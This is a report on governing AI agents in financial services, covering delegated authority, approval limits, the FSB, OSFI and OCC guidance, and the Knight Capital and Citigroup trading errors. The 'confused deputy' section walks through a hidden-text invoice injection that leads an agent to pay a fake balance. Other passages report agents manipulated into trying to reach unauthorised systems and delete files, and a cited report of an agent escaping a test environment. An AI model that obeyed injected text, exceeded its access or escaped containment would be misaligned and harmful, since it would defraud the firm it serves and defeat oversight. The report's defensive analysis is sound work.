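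There are good technical reasons for treating agents differently from conventional scoring models. A scoring model gives the same answer whenever it receives the same data, and it changes only when the bank changes it. An agent may respond differently to identical requests, and its supplier may update the underlying AI model every few weeks, so a validation report can soon be out of date. Testers also cannot cover everything an agent might do. If it takes 20 steps and can choose among five tools at each, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences of tools.

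These are strong reasons not to impose a fixed test or an annual timetable, but SR 26-2 imposes neither. It is not binding and lets banks match the timing and depth of validation to the model. The agencies could have applied the same general principles to AI agents and admitted that the validation methods were unsettled.

Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation who now runs an AI company, recommends in *The Fed Just Told You the Price of the Light Touch* that a bank put its high-risk AI through its existing model risk programme. He also recommends that the bank write down where the methods do not fit and what it does instead. The OCC has since moved some way towards this position. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's November framework treats certain model risk principles as potentially useful for agents, if banks adapt them to how quickly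 the systems change and how unpredictable their outputs are.

Validation would help a bank learn how often an agent makes mistakes, but not whether the agent has too much power. The OCC points out that a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting, so its framework starts with the actions an agent is allowed to take. Even then, a thoroughly validated purchasing agent could make the £9,400 payment to the fraudster without exceeding its permitted actions.

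## Delegated authority for staff and for AI agents

The purchasing agent's £10,000 limit is an example of delegated authority, which is power to approve or carry out defined actions, passed down from the board within stated limits. Companies delegated authority to staff long before software could spend money. In the United States, the law requires listed companies to control how they delegate it.

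Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act requires these companies to keep internal accounting controls that give "reasonable assurances" that staff carry out transactions and access assets only in line with management's "general or specific authorization". The controls must give the same assurances that staff record transactions well enough for the company to prepare its accounts and keep track of its assets, and that they periodically compare the records with the actual assets and deal with any differences. Congress passed the rule in 1977 as part of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, after several hundred companies had admitted to bribes and other questionable payments.

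### General and specific authorisation

General authorisation is permission at the class level. Management sets a standing rule, such as a price list or a customer's credit limit, and lets staff approve every transaction that fits it. Specific authorisation is permission at the action level, where management approves one identified transaction, such as buying a particular warehouse for £3m.

The agent's £10,000 rule is a general authorisation, but it is unclear whether the £9,400 payment complied with it. Management authorised payments to approved suppliers, and the fraudster was not one. However, the agent could identify suppliers only by their entries in the company's records, and it paid the account shown there for the supplier.

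The statute defines reasonable assurances as the degree of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs, so a company does not have to get every payment right. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the rule, investigated nine listed companies that had lost nearly $100m between them to fraudsters who impersonated executives or suppliers by email. It published its report in October 2018. One company paid eight invoices, worth $1.5m in total, after it was falsely told that a supplier's bank details had changed. The SEC brought no charges, and said that being the victim of such a fraud does not in itself show that a company broke the rule.

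Much of what an agent can do falls outside section 13(b)(2)(B). In 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds, including a claim that weak cybersecurity had violated that section. The judge held that the section concerns financial accounting controls. An agent could do great damage by emailing a confidential contract to a competitor without any failure in those controls.

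### Approval limits, separation of duties and dual approval

An authority table shows who may approve what. The company with the purchasing agent might have used this one when people did all its purchasing.

| Action | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| Pay an approved supplier up to £10,000 | Purchasing manager |
| Pay an approved supplier more than £10,000 and up to £100,000 | Purchasing manager and finance director |
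| Pay an approved supplier more than £100,000 | Board |
| Add a supplier or change its bank details | Two accounts staff, one of whom telephones the supplier first |

The approval limits cap what one person can lose in one payment but not in total, so the purchasing manager could approve 30 payments of £9,000. A manager could also split a £24,000 invoice into three payments of £8,000 to avoid troubling the finance director. Companies can deal with this by adding a cumulative limit, such as £50,000 a month for each supplier.

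The table also separates duties so that the accounts staff who edit supplier records cannot approve payments. Anyone who could do both could invent a supplier and pay it. Separating the duties means that fraud needs either two dishonest people or one dishonest person and a careless colleague.

Dual approval requires two people to agree before an action goes ahead. If each approver misses one fraudulent payment in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 100. But approvers often rely on the same evidence. If both check a supplier record that a fraudster has altered, it will probably mislead them both, so the second approval adds little protection.

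An authority table works only if people follow it. At one of the companies in the SEC's 2018 report, an employee bypassed a dual approval rule by telling unqualified subordinates to sign off. At another, an employee misread the authority table and used approval powers that belonged to the chief financial officer. Software can enforce such rules more reliably than people, so in this respect an agent may be easier to control than an employee.

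### How an agent receives its authority

In July 2026, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) issued a bulletin on AI agents, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the access controls in the bulletin have equivalents for staff.

The agent first needs its own identity. If it logs in as the purchasing manager, the payment records will show its payments as the manager's, and it may be able to open everything the manager can, including staff appraisals. OSFI warns that shared or inherited credentials undermine accountability, and suggests a unique identity for each agent.

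Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the access it needs for its task. OSFI suggests combining this with short-lived credentials, issued when the agent needs them. Suppose the agent must pay £6,200 for desks. It requests access from the company's identity system, which checks the agent's identity and whether its role includes paying suppliers. The system then issues a credential that works for ten minutes, only in the payment system, and only for a payment of up to £6,200 to the desk supplier. A thief who found the credential in a log file that evening could not use it, whereas a stolen password might work for months. However, the time limit does not prevent the agent itself from making a mistaken payment within those ten minutes.

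The company can also list the tools the agent may use. OSFI suggests enforcing the list through gateways, which are programs that sit between the agent and other systems and pass on only permitted requests. Unlike a list of prohibited actions, a list of permitted tools blocks anything that nobody thought of. Prohibitions are still useful because an agent can combine permitted tools in harmful ways. For example, an agent that may read the customer database and send emails could email the database to an outsider. OSFI calls this kind of risk tool chaining and gives it as one of its reasons for controlling access.

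At an approval checkpoint, the agent must stop until a person or a separate control approves the next action. OSFI suggests checkpoints for high-impact actions, and the Financial Stability Board's June 2026 consultation draft also suggests them for steps outside the agent's original scope. The checkpoint in effect replaces a general authorisation with a specific one, so the approval should apply only to the exact action. If the finance director approves an £18,000 payment to a supplier and the account number changes before the agent pays, the approval should lapse. How well a checkpoint works also depends on how carefully the approver reviews the action.

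Separation of duties is harder to carry over from staff to AI agents. The company could have one agent update supplier records and another make payments, each with its own identity. But if both agents run on the same AI model and read the same forged email, they may well make the same mistake. An employee who phones the supplier would be a more independent check, and so would a simple program that checks the new account's owner against the bank's records.

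All these limits are stronger when systems outside the agent enforce them. "Never open payroll files" is only an instruction, which later text may lead the agent to ignore. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a test at a large life insurer where testers could manipulate AI agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. Such attempts should fail if the agent's credentials do not give it access to the system.

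Outside enforcement can also fail. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story published by The Express Tribune, reports that an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Companies therefore also need to monitor what their agents do. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests recording an agent's main intermediate steps and looking for signs that it is using more than its task requires. For example, a purchasing agent that started to read customer records would be worth investigating even if its credentials allowed this access.

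### The Financial Stability Board's report and OSFI's bulletin

On 15 October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published the final version of its report. Its 12 practices are voluntary, as DIGIT points out, and firms can adapt them to their size, complexity and the risks of their activities. In its June consultation draft, the FSB said that it did not intend to create an international standard and that adopting the practices would not excuse a firm from national law. A bank that let an agent make large payments on its own would therefore not break any FSB rule, although its national supervisor might object on other grounds.

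The June draft is more detailed on payments. It suggests that firms keep an audit trail of agents' transactions and require human approval or dual authorisation above a value each firm chooses, especially for transactions involving customers' money.

Choosing the threshold is difficult. Suppose the purchasing company makes 2,000 payments a month, of which 1,700 are below £5,000, 200 are between £5,000 and £10,000, and 100 are above £10,000. With a £10,000 threshold, two people have to check each of 100 payments, and the £9,400 payment is not among them. Lowering the threshold to £5,000 would include that payment but triple the number of payments to check. A fraudster who guessed the new threshold could then send an invoice for £4,900.

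The Financial Stability Board's final report is stricter about agents. According to The Express Tribune, the FSB now wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and to oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. A trigger can depend on something other than the amount. If the company had required a person to approve the first payment to any new or changed bank account, the £9,400 payment would have needed approval, and so would a payment of £4,900.

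OSFI's bulletin is also cautiously worded, listing measures that institutions "can consider". It links them to existing guidelines on technology, operational resilience and outside suppliers, so a Canadian bank that ignored the bulletin might still have to explain how it met those guidelines. The bulletin does not mention dual authorisation. It covers keeping access up to date in more detail than the June draft, and suggests regular recertification, in which someone confirms that the agent still needs each of its permissions. Recertification matters because people readily add permissions when an agent gets stuck and seldom remove them afterwards.

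In the United States, the OCC's examiner framework suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow more serious. Banks may classify an agent by those consequences, by how much agency they have given it and by how closely people oversee it. Morrison Foerster notes that the scope of an agent's permissions and whether anyone can reverse its decisions could also be relevant. By these criteria, the purchasing agent would be riskier when it pays a new overseas account than when it orders paper that the company can return.

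The UK's Financial Conduct Authority followed in November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which gives its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy AI agents in financial services.

### Singapore, FINRA and NIST

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and covers every industry. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's autonomy, tools and data before deployment, and decide at which checkpoints a person must approve. Its rule of thumb is that a person should not be able to give an agent more authority than the person has. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a separate document from July, includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The first of its ten principles covers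 least privilege, traceable identity and auditability.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, warned in its December 2025 annual oversight report that an AI agent might act without human approval or go beyond what its user had authorised or intended. It suggested that firms consider tracking agents' actions, restricting what agents can do and deciding where a person should be involved. The report created no new duties, but FINRA's rules already require firms to supervise their business.

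In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how existing identity and authorisation standards might apply to software and AI agents. Much of the paper consists of questions to industry, including how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need to take, and how an agent could prove that it has authority for a specific action.

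Singapore's framework is the most useful of these to a company writing an authority table today, because it deals directly with who can delegate what. FINRA's report is closer to a list of risks. NIST's questions go deeper than either, but a company must decide what its agent may spend before they are answered.

### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a program that someone induces to use its valid authority for their own purpose. The computer scientist Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with an example from a commercial computer service. The service's compiler, which translated programs into a form the computer could run, had permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the service's billing records. Customers could tell the compiler where to save its output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file.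 The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and overwrote it.

An AI agent can make the same mistake with money. In a hypothetical example, a company's approved supplier of printer paper sends it a £600 invoice. The invoice also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to first clear an overdue balance of £8,700 that does not exist.

1. The agent opens the invoice and reads the hidden text along with the rest.
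2. It treats the text as part of its task and prepares an extra payment of £8,700.
3. The identity system confirms that the agent is genuine and that its role includes paying suppliers, so it issues a credential.
4. The payment system confirms that the supplier is approved and the amount is below £10,000, and sends the money.

The supplier had no authority to take money from the company's account, so it used the agent's authority. Nobody stole a password or exceeded a limit. The checks verified which agent was paying, but not whose purpose the payment served. Least privilege, which gives an agent only the permissions its task requires, would limit the damage but not prevent it entirely, because an agent that pays suppliers needs the authority to pay them.

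Hardy's remedy was to require each request to carry the authority for the action. The company could require every payment to match a purchase order that an employee had approved. A false invoice would then not be enough to trigger a payment, because the supplier cannot create a purchase order. The company could also divide the work so that the software reading invoices cannot make payments, and the software making payments receives only a supplier number, an order number and an amount. Both arrangements make the agent less flexible. A genuine late fee, for example, would have no purchase order, so a person would have to handle it.

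Employees can exploit the same weakness, sometimes without meaning to. Suppose an employee who may spend up to £500 asks the agent for a £4,000 laptop. If the payment system checks only the agent's £10,000 limit, the employee can exceed their own limit by £3,500. The system should apply the lower of the two limits, in keeping with Singapore's rule of thumb.

### Sub-delegation

An agent can pass work to other agents, and its authority may go with the work. Suppose a manager gives the purchasing agent £10,000 to organise an office move. The agent creates three sub-agents for removals, furniture and cabling.

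If the purchasing agent copies its credential to all three, each can spend £10,000. If each then creates three more in the same way, there will be 13 agents with a combined spending power of £130,000, although the manager approved only £10,000. The payment records will show the same identity for all 13, so an investigator may not be able to tell which one made a bad payment.

Dividing the authority is safer. The purchasing agent might give £4,000 to the removals agent, £5,000 to the furniture agent and £1,000 to the cabling agent, keeping nothing for itself. Each sub-agent can pass on only part of what it received, so the total stays at £10,000 however many agents are involved. Each credential records who granted it and expires when the task ends. If the manager cancels the move, the identity system can cancel every credential that came from the original grant. The Financial Stability Board's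 draft applies least privilege to both agents and sub-agents, but it does not explain how to divide a budget.

A budget is fairly easy to divide, but conditions can get lost when one agent delegates to another. The manager might require the removal company to be insured. If the purchasing agent tells its sub-agent only to find the cheapest removal company for under £4,000, the sub-agent may hire an uninsured one while staying within its budget and following its instructions.

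The common law has long had a default rule that a person with delegated authority may not pass it on without permission. Companies could sensibly apply the same rule to AI agents. The authority table would then show which agents may create sub-agents, for what tasks, and how many levels of sub-agents are allowed.

### Levels of autonomy

An agent does not need the same freedom in everything it does. The purchasing company might use four levels.

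| Level | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Draft an action that a person then carries out | An order above £100,000 |
| Ask first | Act once a person has approved the particular action | A first payment to a changed bank account |
| Act under supervision | Act while a person monitors and can intervene | A payment of £2,000 to £10,000 |
| Act alone | Act, with people checking a sample afterwards | A smaller payment on a regular order |

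"Ask first" corresponds to what Morrison Foerster calls human-in-the-loop control, and "act under supervision" to human-on-the-loop control. The supervisor must have both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. If the agent pays within two seconds of reading an invoice, nobody can step in. Holding each payment for an hour would give the supervisor time to intervene, with little inconvenience to most suppliers.

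Narayanan and Nagaraj's five-point scale gives each agent a single score for autonomy. Setting a separate level for each kind of action seems better, because a single score has to be either too strict for buying paper or too loose for changing bank accounts.

A company may want to give an agent more freedom as it builds up a good record. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests setting performance-based triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another. But the record has to be very long before the company can learn much from it about rare mistakes. After 500 correct payments in a row, the company can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 0.6%, which could still mean up to about 300 errors a year on 50,000 payments. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 payments without a mistake.

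Relying on these figures also means assuming that future payments will resemble past ones, and fraudsters have a strong incentive to make them different. A record of accurate payments on regular orders is therefore a reasonable basis for giving the agent more freedom with those orders, but a poor basis for letting it pay new accounts on its own.

### Acting within permission

An authority table for staff omits many limits on what they may do. For example, a purchasing manager who may approve spending of up to £10,000 may not use that authority to buy desks that nobody needs. The company does not have to write this down, because employees have a duty to act in their employer's interests and can usually tell what those are. Similarly, under American agency law, a person acting for someone else has actual authority only for what they reasonably believe that person wants them to do.

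If an AI agent may pay approved suppliers up to £10,000, the payment system will accept £9,999 for unwanted desks because it does not check whether a purchase is needed. Companies should therefore be wary of copying an employee's limits straight into an agent's settings. A limit may have been safe for the employee only because the employee also used judgement about what to buy.

In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board suggested that firms using more agents should adapt their human resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final report drops the idea. According to The Express Tribune, it instead warns that agents reason differently from people and may pursue a set goal in unexpected ways. The change seems right, although some personnel controls do suit agents. For example, a company should cancel an agent's access when it retires the agent, as it does when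 an employee leaves.

An agent that runs on a capable model may notice that a supplier's bank details changed yesterday and stop to query the payment, and the company can instruct it to do so. That would be an advantage over older payment software. But the company should not rely on the agent's judgement to justify a higher limit until it has tested how often the agent notices such changes and whether a plausible email can persuade it to make the payment anyway.

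Even specific authorisation might not have stopped the £9,400 payment. A manager who checked it against the company's records would have found an approved supplier, a plausible invoice and a matching account number, because the fraudster's account was already in the records. To discover the fraud, the manager would have had to look elsewhere, perhaps by phoning the supplier on a number from an old invoice.

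## Automated checks on single orders and payments

Brokers have software test every share order just before it goes to the exchange. A computer may send hundreds of orders a second, which leaves no time for the kind of check a manager might make on a single payment, such as phoning the supplier. This is the clearest existing case of a firm deciding whether a particular action should go ahead, but the software can test only what it can measure, such as an order's price and size.

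### The American rule on market access

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule. It covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar venue, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Some brokers had previously let customers' orders reach the market without checking them.

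A broker must now have controls "reasonably designed" to stop:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance
- orders with an abnormal price or size, judged singly or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The broker also needs controls to keep its orders within the law, for example by blocking shares that a particular customer may not trade. It must review all these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

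The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not set the thresholds. National Law Review's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5* (2014) reports that SEC staff think a broker should be able to explain its thresholds. If a threshold starts to block orders, the broker may change it but should record why.

Rule 15c3-5 may soon change slightly. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) proposes to amend it while repealing a rule against trading at a worse price than another venue is displaying. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) describes the change to Rule 15c3-5 as a conforming amendment, so the checks on orders should stay the same. The SEC does not appear to have adopted the proposal yet.

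### The EU's standard for algorithmic trading

The EU's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, known as RTS 6. It applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

RTS 6 specifies the checks a firm must run in more detail than the American rule does. According to the FIX Trading Community, which maintains a messaging standard for trading systems, firms must use price collars to block or cancel orders outside set price limits, and maximum order values to keep unusually large orders out of the market. Firms must also limit the number of shares in an order and the number of messages they send to a trading venue. Once an algorithm has traded a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on.

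RTS 6 lets a firm send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it.

Firms also need a kill switch ("kill functionality" in RTS 6) that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every venue. It cannot undo completed trades, so its value depends on how quickly someone decides to use it. To help people decide quickly, firms must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds. Each year they must assess their algorithms and controls and write a validation report, which senior management approves.

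### The check as an algorithm

The following is a simplified check on a customer's orders to buy shares. The broker has set a price collar *c*, a maximum order value *V* and a total threshold *T*. The software looks up a reference price *r*, such as the price of the last trade. It also keeps a running total *E* of the customer's orders for the day, including those still waiting to trade. For an order to buy *q* shares at price *p*:

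1. If there is no current value for *r*, block the order.
2. If |*p* − *r*| / *r* > *c*, block the order.
3. If *p* × *q* > *V*, block the order.
4. If the order matches too many others from the past few seconds, block it.
5. If *E* + *p* × *q* > *T*, block the order.
6. Otherwise, add *p* × *q* to *E* and send the order.

If the customer later cancels an order, the software subtracts the unfilled part from *E*.

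Step 1 is easy to leave out, but the collar doesn't work without a reliable price. Steps 5 and 6 have to happen as one operation. Suppose the threshold is $10m, the running total is $9.5m, and two servers each receive an order for $400,000 at the same moment. Each server calculates a new total of $9.9m and sends its order, and the customer ends up at $10.3m.

### Orders that break a limit only together

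Suppose the maximum order value is $1m and the customer's total threshold is $10m. A fault in the customer's software produces 25 orders of $480,000 each. The orders are for different shares, so the duplicate test does not catch them.

| Order | Value | Running total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $0.48m | $0.48m | Send |
| 10th | $0.48m | $4.80m | Send |
| 20th | $0.48m | $9.60m | Send |
| 21st | $0.48m | $10.08m | Block |

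Each order is less than half the maximum, but all 25 would total $12m. The cumulative limit blocks the last five, but it does not distinguish faulty orders from genuine ones. It lets through the first 20, which are also faulty, and would block a genuine order for $480,000 placed after them.

The result depends on what the broker counts. If the software counted only completed trades, and eight of the first 20 orders had been completed, it would calculate a running total of $3.84m and send the 21st order. It could easily send all 25 before the total included the outstanding orders.

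A customer who trades through three systems, each with its own $10m threshold, could reach a total of $30m without exceeding any of them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of examiners' findings at brokers, describes firms that relied on several stand-alone control systems without considering them together.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), it lost more than $460m from about 45 minutes of unintended trading on 1 August 2012.

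The fault was in a router that divided customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. Knight was updating the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. It reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

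When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the reused setting started Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped once the parent order was complete. But Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on order size would probably have let nearly all of them through. The trades were errors because Knight had already filled its customers' orders, and a check could have caught this only by comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Knight had no such check, and most of its controls acted on orders before they reached the router.

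An enforced cumulative limit would also have helped. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2m limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Its main monitoring tool relied on people to watch the positions, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5bn of some shares and sold short about $3.15bn of others. A limit would have had to apply to the sum of these positions, about $6.65bn, because the difference between them was only about $350m, which would have made the problem look much smaller.

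From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not act on them before the market opened at 9:30. After trading started, they tried to fix the fault with the router still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, which made those servers run Power Peg as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. It lost roughly $10m per minute of trading, so disconnecting the router early would have been far better than looking for the cause.

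The annual review had not found these gaps. Knight's reviewers mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering whether the router could malfunction. In October 2011 another Knight system had traded on test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5m. Knight fixed that system but did not ask more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders. The chief executive's certificate of March 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied, a drafting error that the chief executive had not noticed.

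Knight paid a $12m penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss was probably the stronger warning to other brokers.

### Citigroup's London trading error, May 2022

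Ten years later, Citigroup's London trading firm had many more automated checks than Knight. They stopped most, but not all, of a very large mistake. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how it happened.

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader wanted to sell $58m of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index, instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of orders worth $444bn.

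The trader did check the total, but in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed a total of −58,000,000, which looked right to someone expecting to sell $58m. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

Hard blocks in Citigroup's order system stopped an order, and the trader could not override them. Soft blocks warned the trader, who could go ahead anyway. The basket triggered both kinds, and the system put all 711 warnings into one pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader could override every soft block with one click, without scrolling down, and did so. One soft block applied to baskets above $100m, but its warning did not state the basket's value because of the missing price data.

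The hard blocks still stopped any single order above $2bn or 200 million shares. A second window then showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196bn, and the trader clicked "OK". The orders went to a trading algorithm designed to sell the shares gradually over the day.

| What happened | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader created the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stopped orders | 58 | $248bn |
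| Algorithmic trading system refused orders | 7 | $7bn |
| Controls suspended orders during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6bn |

The basket started trading just before 8:57. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 9:07 and cancelled the orders at 9:10, after several attempts. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4bn of shares, and several European share indices had dropped briefly, one by just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48m.

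The people monitoring the algorithms did not stop the sale. The staff normally responsible were on leave, and the team covering for them did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. Another team did not receive most of the alerts it should have because its software filtered them out. It emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

The FCA fined the firm £27.8m. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a further £33.9m, for a total of about £61.6m. Both fines reflect a 30% discount for early settlement.

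### When to use a hard block

A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the sale. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4bn. The London basket was 111 times that size. London would have lost almost no business to such a block, since a genuine sale of $58m would have been far below the limit. The firm added a block within two weeks of the error and cut the limit on single orders from $2bn to $250m.

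A soft block suits an order that is unusual but may well be right. For example, a pension fund that is changing its investments might sell ten times as much as it ever has. Only someone who knows about the change can tell that the order is genuine, so the software should require confirmation. But the confirmation is useful only if the person reads the warning and has some reason to take it seriously. After a smaller incident at Citigroup in November 2020, a trader said that a similar pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. A trader who has dismissed the same warning many times without consequence will probably dismiss it again.

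Citigroup could have learned how its soft blocks were working by reviewing when traders overrode them. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the firm's internal auditors pointed out in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring overrides in several systems, including the one the trader used in 2022. FINRA describes a better arrangement, in which staff follow written steps before releasing an order and record their reasons, and a supervisor separately reviews those reasons.

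A soft block on an AI agent's order has to send the decision to someone else. If the agent can dismiss the warning itself, the mistaken belief that led to the order may lead it to do so.

Hard blocks can fail as well. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off one set of checks because another system was already running them. A software bug also switched off the test for duplicate orders. Nobody noticed until May, when the firm's router started sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for the same share and the exchange alerted the firm. The router generated more than a million orders before staff stopped it. The firm had tested its controls one system at a time and had never followed an order through all the systems.

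### Sanctions screening and fraud holds

In sanctions screening, a bank's software compares the names on a payment with official lists of people and organisations that the bank is not allowed to pay. The software has to allow for spelling variations, so it also flags innocent people with similar names. The bank holds any payment with a possible match while staff compare other details, such as dates of birth.

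These holds are a particular problem for instant payments, which must arrive within ten seconds in the EU. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to screen their own customers against the EU's sanctions lists at least once a day, instead of screening each instant payment in euros.

A bank's software usually checks for fraud by estimating how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, rather than by matching it against a list. The estimate is based on features such as a new recipient, an unusual amount or an unfamiliar device, and the software holds the payments with the highest scores. In the UK, a bank may delay a payment until the fourth business day after receiving the instruction if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has tricked the payer.

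False alarms are hard to avoid because fraud is rare. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its software flags 80 of the fraudulent payments and only 0.5% of the genuine ones, but that 0.5% is about 5,000 payments, so more than 98% of the alerts are false. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, staff will spend about 850 hours on them. The bank might consider this worthwhile, since 80 frauds of £9,400 each would total £752,000. But about 5,000 honest customers would have to wait for their payments.

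Share orders are easier to check for errors than invoices, because software can compare each order with a recent market price and invoices have no market price.

A bank may still know things its customer does not. Before sending the £9,400 payment, the bank could have asked the receiving bank whether the account name matched the supplier's. It might also have already had reports from other victims who had paid the same account. Either could have exposed the fraud, unless the fraudster had opened a new account in a name very similar to the supplier's.

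### What a numerical limit cannot judge

An order or payment can be within its numerical limits and still be wrong, sometimes because of deception, as with the £9,400 payment.

Checks on single orders can also miss a trader's hidden purpose. In a form of market manipulation called spoofing, a trader places large orders to buy a share, intending to cancel them before they trade. Other people see the apparent demand and push up the price, and the trader sells to them. An honest trader may place the same order and cancel it because the market has moved, so no limit on price or size can distinguish the two. A pattern of hundreds of cancelled orders may distinguish them, which is why RTS 6 also requires an automated surveillance system to look for manipulation.

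Judging fairness often requires comparing one action with another. Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy a large number of shares, and the broker first buys some for itself, expecting the customer's order to raise the price. Both orders may be within every limit, and a check on either one alone would not show that the broker treated the customer unfairly by going first.

Limits can still reduce the harm from wrongful actions that they cannot detect. The FCA pointed out that a hard block on the value of a basket also protects against deliberate misuse of the order system. The block would cap how much a person could sell in one basket, whatever their purpose.

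### Why firms resist tighter limits

A tighter limit stops more mistakes but also more genuine orders. If a block had delayed the $58m sale that Citigroup's trader intended, and the market had fallen 1% in the meantime, the firm would have lost about $580,000. The May 2022 error cost as much as 83 such delays. The value of a tighter limit therefore depends on how often it would stop genuine orders, which a firm can estimate by testing the limit on its past orders.

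The right limit also changes with the market. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a certain percentage. The firm raised this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the COVID pandemic made prices unusually volatile. The increase was probably reasonable, because a 5% limit would have kept interrupting normal trades. But nobody reviewed the new limit until after the error two years later. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that restoring the 5% limit would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

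In another Citigroup system, traders could change their own limit on the maximum value of a trade. They did so about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the firm's policy required, and they did not know that they needed it. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but the firm had no reliable way to tell which changes were sensible.

FINRA recommends that brokers have a process for temporarily raising limits and returning them to their original values. In March 2020, Citigroup could have raised its price limit from 5% to 15% for a month and set the software to restore 5% afterward unless someone outside the trading desk approved an extension.

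## Human review, reasons and appeals in individual decisions

Organisations rely on people to judge whether an automated decision about an individual, such as a loan applicant, is fair, because limits on price or size, which can stop a faulty share order, cannot test for fairness. An employee may review the decision before it takes effect, or the applicant may challenge it afterwards.

### How many decisions a person sees

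The June 2026 draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB) lists several forms of human oversight, which differ mainly in how many decisions a person reviews. In "human-in-the-loop" oversight, a person approves every decision, such as a lending officer confirming each refusal that a credit-scoring program recommends. With an approval checkpoint, a person approves only selected actions.

In "human-on-the-loop" oversight, a person intervenes periodically or only where necessary, for example when the program's output has a low confidence score. The bank might send an officer the applications close to the cut-off and let the program decide the clear cases, which nobody would review before the bank replied to the applicants.

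In "human-in-command" oversight, people decide how much autonomy a system has, set its guardrails and manage its overall impact. The FSB intends this form for highly autonomous systems such as AI agents. For example, a head of lending might let a program refuse credit card applications but not mortgage applications, without judging any applicant personally.

The FSB also counts appeals, which it calls "contestability", as a form of oversight. It considers oversight meaningful only if the people doing it have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A lending officer who cannot see an applicant's income lacks the ability. One who needs the head of lending's consent to overturn a score lacks the authority, and one whose bonus depends on the number of files closed has little incentive.

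### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

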